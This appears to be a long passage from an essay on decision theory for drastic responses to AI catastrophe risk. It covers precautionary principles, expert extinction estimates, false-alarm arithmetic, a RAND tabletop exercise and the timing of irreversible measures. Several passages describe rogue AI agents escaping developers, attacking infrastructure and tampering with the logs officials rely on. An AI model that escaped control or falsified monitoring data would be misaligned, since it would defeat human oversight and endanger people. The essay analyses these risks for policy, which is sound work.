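The first condition holds by assumption, because nobody has reliable probabilities here. The condition about gains holds for people who mainly expect AI to make them richer, because they would get the same income two years later. It doesn't hold for a patient who will die within those two years and whom a better AI might have saved. Gardiner's condition depends on what the decision-makers care about, and in a population of billions some people will care a great deal about what they give up.

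Gardiner's condition about unacceptable outcomes holds if going ahead might realistically lead to extinction. But the worst outcome of a pause must also be acceptable. If only one leading developer paused, a less careful rival might build the dangerous system anyway, so the worst outcome would be as bad as before. Gardiner's conditions therefore give fairly good support to a short pause by every leading developer, but much less to a pause by one company.

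An internet shutdown does worse on every condition. Officials know that a long shutdown would interrupt medical care, payments and food deliveries, and they can partly predict the harm. They would be accepting that harm to avoid an AI catastrophe whose probability they may not be able to estimate reliably.

The condition about gains clearly fails, because people would give up ordinary life, including hospital care, and nobody regards that as a small gain beyond the minimum. There may not even be a safe minimum, because copies of the AI already running would keep running. This is like a family insuring its house for a premium that might bankrupt it, with a company that might not pay.

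Leaving the internet on might have an unacceptable outcome, as the last condition requires. But shutting it down might too, which would leave no acceptable option under maximin. The exception would be a shutdown certain to stop an AI that might otherwise kill everyone. Its worst outcome would be terrible but survivable, and officials could reasonably value survival far above anything else they stood to lose. But nobody has suggested that a real shutdown would be so reliable.

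Assuming the worst when probabilities are unknown is of little help to supporters of a shutdown, because a consistent pessimist would also assume that the shutdown would fail. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls this pessimism ambiguity-aversion and distinguishes it from risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes.

Other arguments for precaution in climate policy also rely on the worst case of acting being less bad than the worst case of not acting. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon compares wasting money on unnecessary precautions with a runaway release of methane that could make survival on Earth very difficult. Simon Caney argues that rich countries can cut emissions without violating anyone's human rights, whereas failing to cut them might lead to catastrophic violations. Both arguments fit a mild pause reasonably well, but they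 don't fit a drastic measure, since an unnecessary shutdown would waste lives as well as money.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution. It argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. This seems a fair warning against expecting one rule to cover every measure from suspending a model to detonating a warhead.

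### The ruin argument

A different argument for precaution is that some risks are never worth taking, whatever the benefits. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) compare humanity to a gambler, who can try to win his money back after losing most of it but has to stop playing if he loses everything. They call this total loss ruin, which for humanity includes extinction.

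Taleb and colleagues raise the familiar objection that people who accept one small risk of extinction will go on accepting others. If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, ruin is more than 99 per cent likely after 50,000 gambles. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

The second part of their reasoning is that ruin is an infinite harm, because they measure harm by both the amount of destruction and how long it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero therefore gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. By this reasoning, an AI that might cure cancer would be unacceptable if it carried any genuine risk of extinction. They respond similarly to the argument that genetically modified crops could remedy famine, comparing the argument to telling the poor to play Russian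 roulette.

They also think doubt about the evidence should make people more careful. If a model of the danger is unreliable, the truth could be better or much worse than predicted, and the worse possibility matters more when the harm can't be undone. Read makes the same point in *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, arguing against people who treat uncertainty about the climate as a reason to relax.

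The ruin argument favors strict limits on AI development but gives little support to drastic measures. Taleb and colleagues warn that actions meant to prevent harm "by additional intervention" are dangerous, because their side effects may create the risks they were supposed to remove. They would rather remove the activity that causes the threat, or put up barriers so that a failure in one place can't spread. Halting the training of new models and separating hospitals and power stations from the public internet both fit this advice. Setting off nuclear weapons or releasing a hunter/killer AI would be the kind of intervention they distrust. A sudden internet shutdown is harder to classify, since it puts up barriers but also breaks systems that billions of people depend on.

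They also limit the argument to harm that is widespread and irreversible. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident would be local. This brings them close to the extinction-only rule, since their principle would not normally cover a disaster from which humanity could recover. But they offer the principle as a reason to avoid risky activities, and blacking out a continent would be one.

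The repetition argument is convincing about a policy of accepting one gamble after another, but much less so about a single decision, since a one-in-10,000 risk taken once is still a one-in-10,000 risk. The infinity argument has a worse problem. If doing nothing carried a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a drastic measure a 1 per cent chance, both would have an infinite expected loss, so the argument would give officials no reason to prefer the measure. Comparing the two chances directly, as the break-even formula does when both options risk extinction, avoids this.

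It is also hard to refuse every trade between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits. Taleb and colleagues say that some risks are effectively zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. That argument covers crossing the road, but not building a new vaccine laboratory or a new chip. But Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved results that illustrate how hard it is to make two plausible versions of the principle consistent with accepting any such trade. People who find the principle compelling may take this as a reason to refuse all trades, though most governments would more likely give up the principle.

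### When precaution forbids everything

The strong precautionary principle forbids risky steps until someone has shown them to be safe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks it is useless because it "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids both, along with everything in between.

The philosopher Martin Peterson once proposed a version of precaution that rules out every option with any chance of ending in catastrophe. In an AI emergency, officials following this rule would have to reject leaving the AI alone, the internet shutdown and the nuclear pulses, which would leave them with nothing to choose.

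Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing out on something new. Two people could therefore disagree about the shutdown while both sincerely claiming to follow the principle. Someone who has just watched a film about a murderous AI may see the shutdown as cautious, while someone whose mother is on a ventilator may see it as reckless.

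Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. That is a good defence of a mild pause, which would do much less harm than the disaster it is meant to prevent. But drastic measures could, by definition, do serious and widespread harm themselves, so Sunstein's objection is still a serious problem for them.

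In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. Governments should take special care to prevent the worst outcomes even if they can't estimate how likely those outcomes are, but they should also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. This principle could justify requiring off switches or paying for emergency food stores. It would justify a drastic measure only if officials had examined the worst harm the measure could do as carefully as the worst the AI could do.

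In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson considered a principle on which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, and objected that the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. He compared the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. One reply to Pascal is that God might instead reward people who believe only what the evidence supports. Similarly, an AI might kill everyone if it keeps running, but switching it off might remove the only thing that would have stopped a later plague.

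The usual answer is that precaution is warranted only when the threat is a realistic possibility. Writers on precaution seem to agree on this, according to Jeroen Hopster. David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is realistic by asking, for example, whether it fits what scientists already know and whether anything like it has happened before. The plague story would fail such a test unless somebody could say which plague and how the AI would have stopped it.

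But nuclear retaliation against a campaign of pulses would pass the filter, because Vermeer could explain how it would happen. An AI escaping its developers would pass too, because OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, though what an escaped AI could do next is much more speculative. The filter removes the silliest of Manson's cases but leaves the difficult ones, in which both the AI and the remedy are realistic dangers.

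### Steel's test of consistency

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, offers a way to handle these cases. He thinks a usable version of the precautionary principle must specify how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides this requirement into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to recommend a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution among those that meet the consistency requirement.

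Suppose a government adopts the rule "prevent any disaster that could realistically kill a million people". The rule covers an AI attack. But if an internet shutdown could realistically kill 10 million people, the same rule forbids the shutdown, so the government can't consistently use the rule to justify it.

The government could raise the rule's severity threshold to 100 million deaths. The rule would then permit the shutdown, provided that a shutdown couldn't realistically kill that many people. The government could also require stronger evidence. If there were strong evidence that the AI would kill a million people but only weak evidence that a shutdown would, the rule could then recommend the shutdown without also forbidding it.

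Steel's test therefore sets a minimum severity without using probabilities. The disaster must either be worse than anything the measure could realistically cause or be supported by stronger evidence. For the shutdown in the example, that minimum is far short of extinction. For nuclear pulses, it might be extinction or close to it, because a nuclear war could kill billions. If the pulses could realistically cause extinction too, no severity would be high enough, and only stronger evidence could justify them.

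Efficiency adds a useful limit on the choice of remedy. If cutting the power to five known data centres would stop the AI, officials shouldn't shut down the whole internet, even if the rule permits both.

The weakness of this approach is that officials themselves choose how severe a threat must be and how much evidence is required. A government that wanted to act could set these thresholds so that the AI met them but the remedy did not. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the thresholds before any particular AI was under suspicion, though they would still be relying on somebody's judgement of what is realistic.

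### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Some people would rather return to expected value, using whatever rough probabilities they can defend. This brings back a problem that precaution was supposed to avoid, which is that a large enough possible loss outweighs everything else even when its probability is tiny. If the calculation includes Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, for example, officials could justify killing tens of millions of people on a suspicion they thought was almost certainly wrong.

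In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger promises you a vast reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Somebody who wanted a data centre destroyed could similarly claim that it threatened 10^40 future lives instead of 10^16, and an opponent could make the same claim about the attack. The decision would then depend on whether one unmeasurable probability was slightly larger than another, and the people the attack would certainly kill would hardly affect the result.

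An obvious solution is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men do not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about one in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times smaller. Monton's cut-off would give full weight to a one-in-a-million suspicion that Buffon's would treat as zero.

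A cut-off of Buffon's size would stop officials from killing people over far-fetched fears, but it could also lead them to dismiss a serious risk if someone divided it into enough scenarios. A 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe might consist of 200 scenarios, each with a chance of one in 20,000, and an official who applied the cut-off to each of them would conclude that there was no danger. Similarly, if 1,000 projects each carried a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5 per cent. Officials would have to apply the cut-off to the total risk, and it isn't obvious whether that means the total for a year, a century or the whole of history.

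Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter a great deal to people who discount tiny probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of extinction from AI would be too large to dismiss on those grounds.

Another solution is to cap the total value assigned to saving lives, so that each additional life adds less once the number is very large. Saving 10^40 lives would then count for almost no more than saving 10^16. But officials would have to accept that, beyond some point, saving ten times as many people is hardly better.

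Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has some unpalatable implication. Suppose an official is certain to save a million people, but is offered a series of swaps. Each swap multiplies the number of people she could save by ten and reduces her chance of success to 99 per cent of what it was. Each seems worth taking, but after 2,000 swaps she has given up the certainty of saving a million people for roughly a one-in-500-million chance of saving an unimaginably large number.

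If she accepts every swap, her theory is what they call reckless. If she refuses at some point, it is timid, because she passes up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. She could also say that each swap is an improvement although the last position is worse than the first. But then "better than" is no longer transitive, and someone could lead her through a series of swaps back to where she started, charging her a little for each one.

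For drastic measures, timidity seems easiest to accept, since recklessness could mean killing millions of people for a tiny reduction in risk. Timidity is harder to defend when the precaution would do little harm. Suppose that suspending one model for an afternoon would remove a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction. Nearly everyone would want the company to suspend it, but an official who treated that chance as zero would have no reason to request the suspension.

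## Unreliable risk estimates and false alarms

Officials deciding whether to halt AI development would have to rely mostly on the opinions of researchers and forecasters, who disagree enormously. In an emergency, officials would also have a warning about a particular AI, but it could be false.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. In one question, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The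 mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 per cent or less, and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more, according to the political writer Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The higher median may not mean that researchers had become more worried. One of the four similar questions the group used in 2023 already had a median of 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

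Three newer surveys asked about catastrophes more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The news site Cybernews surveyed AI researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

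| Survey | Who answered | Harm they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | A panel of AI experts | An AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
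| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar harm within five years | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | An AI catastrophe this century | Over four in ten researchers answered 10% or more |

None of these surveys gives the chance of extinction alone, which someone who accepts the extinction-only rule would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe includes events that leave nearly 90 per cent of people alive. The Delphi study's definition includes a financial loss of $100 billion, which is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths if a life is worth $10 million.

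The estimates depend heavily on how severe the harm is. The Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1 per cent if progress was slow and 5 per cent if it was rapid.

Risk estimates also depend on who answers. When researchers put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The question was slightly different, and people who go to a talk about existential risk are probably more worried than most. The AI Impacts survey may have a milder form of this problem, since only about a tenth of the people contacted in 2024 replied.

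Some current and former employees of AI companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. They may know the newest systems better than most survey respondents, but people who aren't worried have less reason to publicly give an estimate.

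The spread is wide enough to reverse a decision. In one version of Jones's model, a permanent halt is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above 4.9 per cent. Someone using that threshold would support a halt if they relied on the median answer from December 2024, but oppose it if they relied on the lower-quartile answer.

### An estimate built from survival stories

Instead of asking for a single number, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the question into four smaller ones. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

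1. Technical plateau: nobody ever works out how to build an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into such an AI.
3. Alignment: people build it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy them.
4. Oversight: some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. The table shows the results for five imaginary people. Each figure for a survival story is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed.

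| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each survival story, but their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

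Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable because every survival story faces a serious obstacle. AI keeps improving as companies spend more on it, so we can't rely on a technical plateau. A ban would need agreement among countries and companies that are racing each other. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5 per cent. To get below that figure, even someone who is 80 per cent sure that nobody will ever build powerful AI would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would work if somebody did.

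This method helps show why two people disagree, but it provides no evidence about how likely a ban is or how well oversight would work. The result also depends on the number of survival stories, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that there might be others. If the moderate optimist added a fifth with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of destruction would fall to about 3.1 per cent, below both their 5 per cent and the 3.75 per cent at which the invented measure breaks even against extinction.

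They use "destruction" to mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. Someone could therefore accept a very high estimate of the long-term risk and still think the risk this year was too low to justify a blackout.

The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent assumes an even chance that humanity bans dangerous AI. If officials rejected a ban because 6.25 per cent seemed low enough, they would remove one of the four ways to survive, and the risk would be 12.5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of destruction under a particular policy may be more useful for decisions. Survey answers have a similar flaw. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict AI, so their optimism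 is a poor argument against restricting it.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers can use the laws of physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, and they think a precise number makes a guess look more reliable than it is.

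A good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are reliable. A forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance to events that really have a 0.01 per cent chance is wrong by a factor of 100, but it would take hundreds of similar forecasts to expose the mistake. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

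Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. Protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would be an example, because criminals attack hospitals anyway.

The usual reply is that refusing to estimate a risk is still a choice. If officials reject a measure that breaks even at a 3.75 per cent chance of catastrophe, they are acting as though the chance were lower, whether or not they write down a number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, seems to accept both sides of this argument. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, according to International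 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that rejecting a measure doesn't always mean assigning the risk a low probability. A government may need much better evidence to harm people than to leave them alone, so it could refuse to black out a country without believing the AI was safe. This is a good answer for drastic measures, but it gives officials less reason to reject a measure that does little harm.

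Another commenter on Hanania's article thought that 2 and 17 per cent chances of extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case governments should try to make the risk many times smaller. That seems right for funding safety research, but a measure that breaks even at a 3.75 per cent risk would be justified if the chance were 17 per cent and unjustified if it were 2 per cent.

### How often an alarm would be real

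A warning about a particular AI would give officials new evidence, but perhaps less than they expect. In a hypothetical example, a real threat arises in one year out of 1,000, and a warning system catches 90 per cent of real threats but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other years.

Over 100,000 years, a real threat would occur in 100 years, and the system would catch 90 of them. In the other 99,900 years it would give 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms would be real, so after an alarm the chance of a real threat is about 8 per cent. Many people would guess 90 per cent because they forget how rare real threats are.

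If every real threat would kill all 8 billion people, the invented measure breaks even at a 3.75 per cent chance that the threat is real, or at 5.6 per cent if the measure itself has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. An 8 per cent chance exceeds both, so expected-value reasoning would still favour the measure, even though it would kill many people and the alarm was probably false.

But an 8 per cent chance that the threat is real after an alarm is too low to justify the measure if the AI would kill only 500 million people, because the break-even probability is then 60 per cent. It is also too low if the measure would remove only a twentieth of the risk, which makes the break-even probability 15 per cent. If only one real threat in ten would kill everyone, the chance of extinction after an alarm is about 0.8 per cent.

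A government that used the measure after every alarm would use it about 11 times in 1,000 years, and ten of those alarms would be false. Since the measure causes 60 million expected deaths each time, using it after the false alarms would kill about 600 million people on average.

Nobody knows how often real threats arise, so the disagreement among experts also matters in an emergency. If real threats arose once in 100 years, the chance that an alarm was real would be about 48 per cent. If they arose once in 10,000 years, it would be less than 1 per cent. Two officials could therefore trust a warning system equally and still disagree about whether to act on an alarm.

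Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the few threats that the system misses. If the system gave a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of years without a threat, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 8 to 47 per cent. If it caught every threat instead, the chance would rise only to 9 per cent.

A second, independent check would help even more, because if a separate system with the same accuracy confirmed the alarm, the chance of a real threat would be about 89 per cent. American officers relied on such checks on 9 November 1979, when computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, but the satellites and radar stations that would have detected real missiles showed none, and the officers called off the alert within minutes.

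Officials might not be able to check an AI alarm as reliably. Missiles can't alter the radar that tracks them, but a rogue AI might tamper with every log that officials consulted, so two systems that agreed might both be showing falsified data. People could also fake an alarm. A hostile government might get American officials to shut down their own networks by convincing them that a rogue AI was loose. Paper records and in-person inspections of machines would be slower than software checks, but harder to manipulate.

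### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In RAND's exercise with a mock security committee, the players faced a disaster that was real within the scenario but had an unknown cause. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, in four two-hour sessions over two months starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials, seven of them senior. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

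In the first half, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

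The players' preferred response to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so misidentifying the cause could have turned an AI emergency into a war.

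Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also made the players more willing to respond aggressively and take preventive steps, even disruptive ones. This may be rational, since one attack makes another more likely, but poor information could lead officials to take a drastic measure that better information would show to be unnecessary.

They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

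The players lacked much of what they needed for a more targeted response. They had no quick way to trace the attack or study the AI, and the government would have depended on private companies for information about the affected networks. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether anyone could shut down only those. They also wanted better estimates of the harm their own emergency measures would do. In the second half, they suggested ways to attack the AI, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but were unsure how best to do it.

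In all four sessions, players wanted backups for essential services and a private channel to China to be set up in advance. In one session, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would use to coordinate a response. In two sessions, players disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because frightened people might also destroy equipment the government needed.

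The exercise didn't test how sure officials should be before they act against an AI, because the organisers told the players in the second half that AI agents were responsible. Real officials might never get such a clear answer, or might get it only after they had chosen a response.

### When any one actor can act alone

Suppose five governments could each launch a campaign of nuclear pulses on its own. They all want what is best for humanity, and the campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is above 3.75 per cent. Their estimates of that chance are 0.5, 1, 2, 2.5 and 5 per cent. The average is 2.2 per cent and four of the five would not launch, but the campaign goes ahead because the government with the highest estimate can act alone.

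When several well-meaning people can each take a step alone, and each relies only on their own judgement, it will happen more often than it should. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The problem gets worse as more people can act. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of deciding that an unjustified measure is justified, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 per cent with five governments and 88 per cent with 20.

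Requiring more governments to agree reduces the risk of an unjustified measure but makes them more likely to miss a real threat. The table uses invented numbers. It assumes that each of five governments has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified measure and an 80 per cent chance of supporting a justified one, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance of taking an unjustified measure | Chance of taking a justified measure |
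|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

A majority rule does well on both counts here, while requiring all five to agree would block two-thirds of the justified measures. But real governments often share intelligence and might all believe the same false report, which would make a majority less reliable than it appears in the table.

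It would therefore be unwise to let any single government or agency decide to use a drastic measure, such as detonating a warhead. The case for sharing the decision is much weaker for mild measures. If any of 20 engineers could suspend a model, the most nervous would sometimes do it for no good reason. But the company would lose only some business, so it could reasonably give many people that power.

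Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that when people can't vote, they can share their evidence before anyone acts. If that is impossible too, a government that is about to act alone should ask why the others haven't acted. If the others have seen the same evidence and decided against acting, the government should probably become less confident. But it should give their inaction less weight if they haven't seen the evidence, or if they would suffer less from the disaster.

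The unilateralist's curse also affects AI development. If any of ten companies can build a dangerous system, the least worried one decides whether it gets built. Supporters of a worldwide halt can cite this against leaving the decision to each company, and their opponents can cite it against letting each country bomb the data centres it fears.

Agreement among governments takes time, though, and an emergency might not allow much. Suppose a rogue AI doubles its number of copies every hour. After a three-hour meeting, there would be eight times as many copies to find, and after an all-day meeting there might be too many for any measure to work. If every government had a veto, the least alarmed one would decide whether to act, and one that hoped to profit from the AI could block the others on purpose.

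Officials could avoid some of this delay by allowing one person to order a brief, limited step while the others deliberate. For example, a duty officer could disconnect a suspect data centre for six hours, and it would then be reconnected unless a majority voted to keep it offline. This approach would not work for a nuclear pulse, because the damage would be done before the others voted.

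## Irreversibility and when to act

Nobody can undo a nuclear pulse or recall a rogue AI that has copied itself beyond reach. When officials face an irreversible choice and expect to know more soon, they may do best to wait, even if acting now looks better than never acting.

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves this value out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that a government can either develop or preserve. The government can preserve the land now and still develop it later, but it can't undo development.

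Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would be worth $60 million. The forest it would flood is worth $100 million if a rare plant there yields a drug, and nothing if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. On average the forest is worth $50 million, so a government that had to choose today should build the dam. But if tests on the plant will be finished in a year, the government can wait and then choose whichever is worth more. Half the time it will keep a forest worth $100 million, and half the time it will build a dam worth $60 million, for an average of $80 million. If F is the value of the forest, D is the value of the dam and E stands for an average, then

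option value = E[the larger of F and D] − the larger of E[F] and E[D]

which here is 80 − 60, or $20 million. If a year without the dam's electricity costs $5 million, the government should wait.

Option value can be zero but not negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns and build the dam anyway. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Without the tests, the government would lose $5 million by waiting and then face the same choice.

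The result is well established for all-or-nothing choices such as the dam, but less so for choices of degree, such as how fast to develop AI, where economists have found exceptions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are unusual and probably don't matter much in practice.

### Irreversibility on both sides

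In the land example, only the dam is irreversible, so the advice to keep options open is clear. With AI, the same advice can support either side. Someone who fears losing control of AI wants to keep the option of stopping it, while someone who fears a blackout wants to leave the power on until the evidence improves.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the same conflict in environmental policy. A power company that has installed expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may do permanent damage in the meantime, which is a reason to act early. Pindyck offers no general rule about which matters more. Both effects grow with the amount of uncertainty and with how quickly people expect to resolve it. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, writes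 that in environmental policy the irreversible cost of acting often outweighs the irreversible damage from waiting. That may not hold when the danger could include extinction.

The argument that "we may never get another chance" doesn't by itself settle whether to take drastic measures, because the deaths of patients in a blackout would be irreversible too. The argument is more useful for comparing drastic measures with mild ones, which officials can mostly reverse, though they can't recover the lost time.

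### A two-period example

In another invented example, an AI catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cause 1,000 units of harm. A drastic measure would certainly prevent it, but would itself cause 60 units of harm. Officials can act now, or wait until next year, when they will know for sure whether the threat is real.

Never acting has an expected loss of 100, compared with 60 for acting now. By the break-even formula, the measure is worthwhile at any risk above 6 per cent, so a 10 per cent risk seems to justify it.

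If they wait, there is a 90 per cent chance that they will find there was no threat and pay nothing. There is a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. In that case, let w be the chance that by next year it is too late to stop it. They then pay 1,000 with probability w and 60 otherwise, so the expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × [60(1 − w) + 1,000w] = 6 + 94w

Although the risk is well above the break-even probability, officials should still wait unless the delay itself is very dangerous, with w above about 57 per cent. If w is 20 per cent, for example, the chance of catastrophe would need to be 24 per cent, not 6 per cent, for acting immediately to be better than waiting.

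Now suppose officials can also order a reversible pause, which causes a loss of 5 and ensures that it won't be too late to act next year. The pause and the measure together cause an average loss of 11, with 5 from the pause and an average of 6 from the measure. If w exceeds about 5 per cent, pausing is better than simply waiting.

| Policy | w = 0 | w = 20% | w = 50% | w = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
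| Never act | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use the drastic measure now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then decide | 6 | 24.8 | 53 | 81.2 |
| Pause, then decide | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

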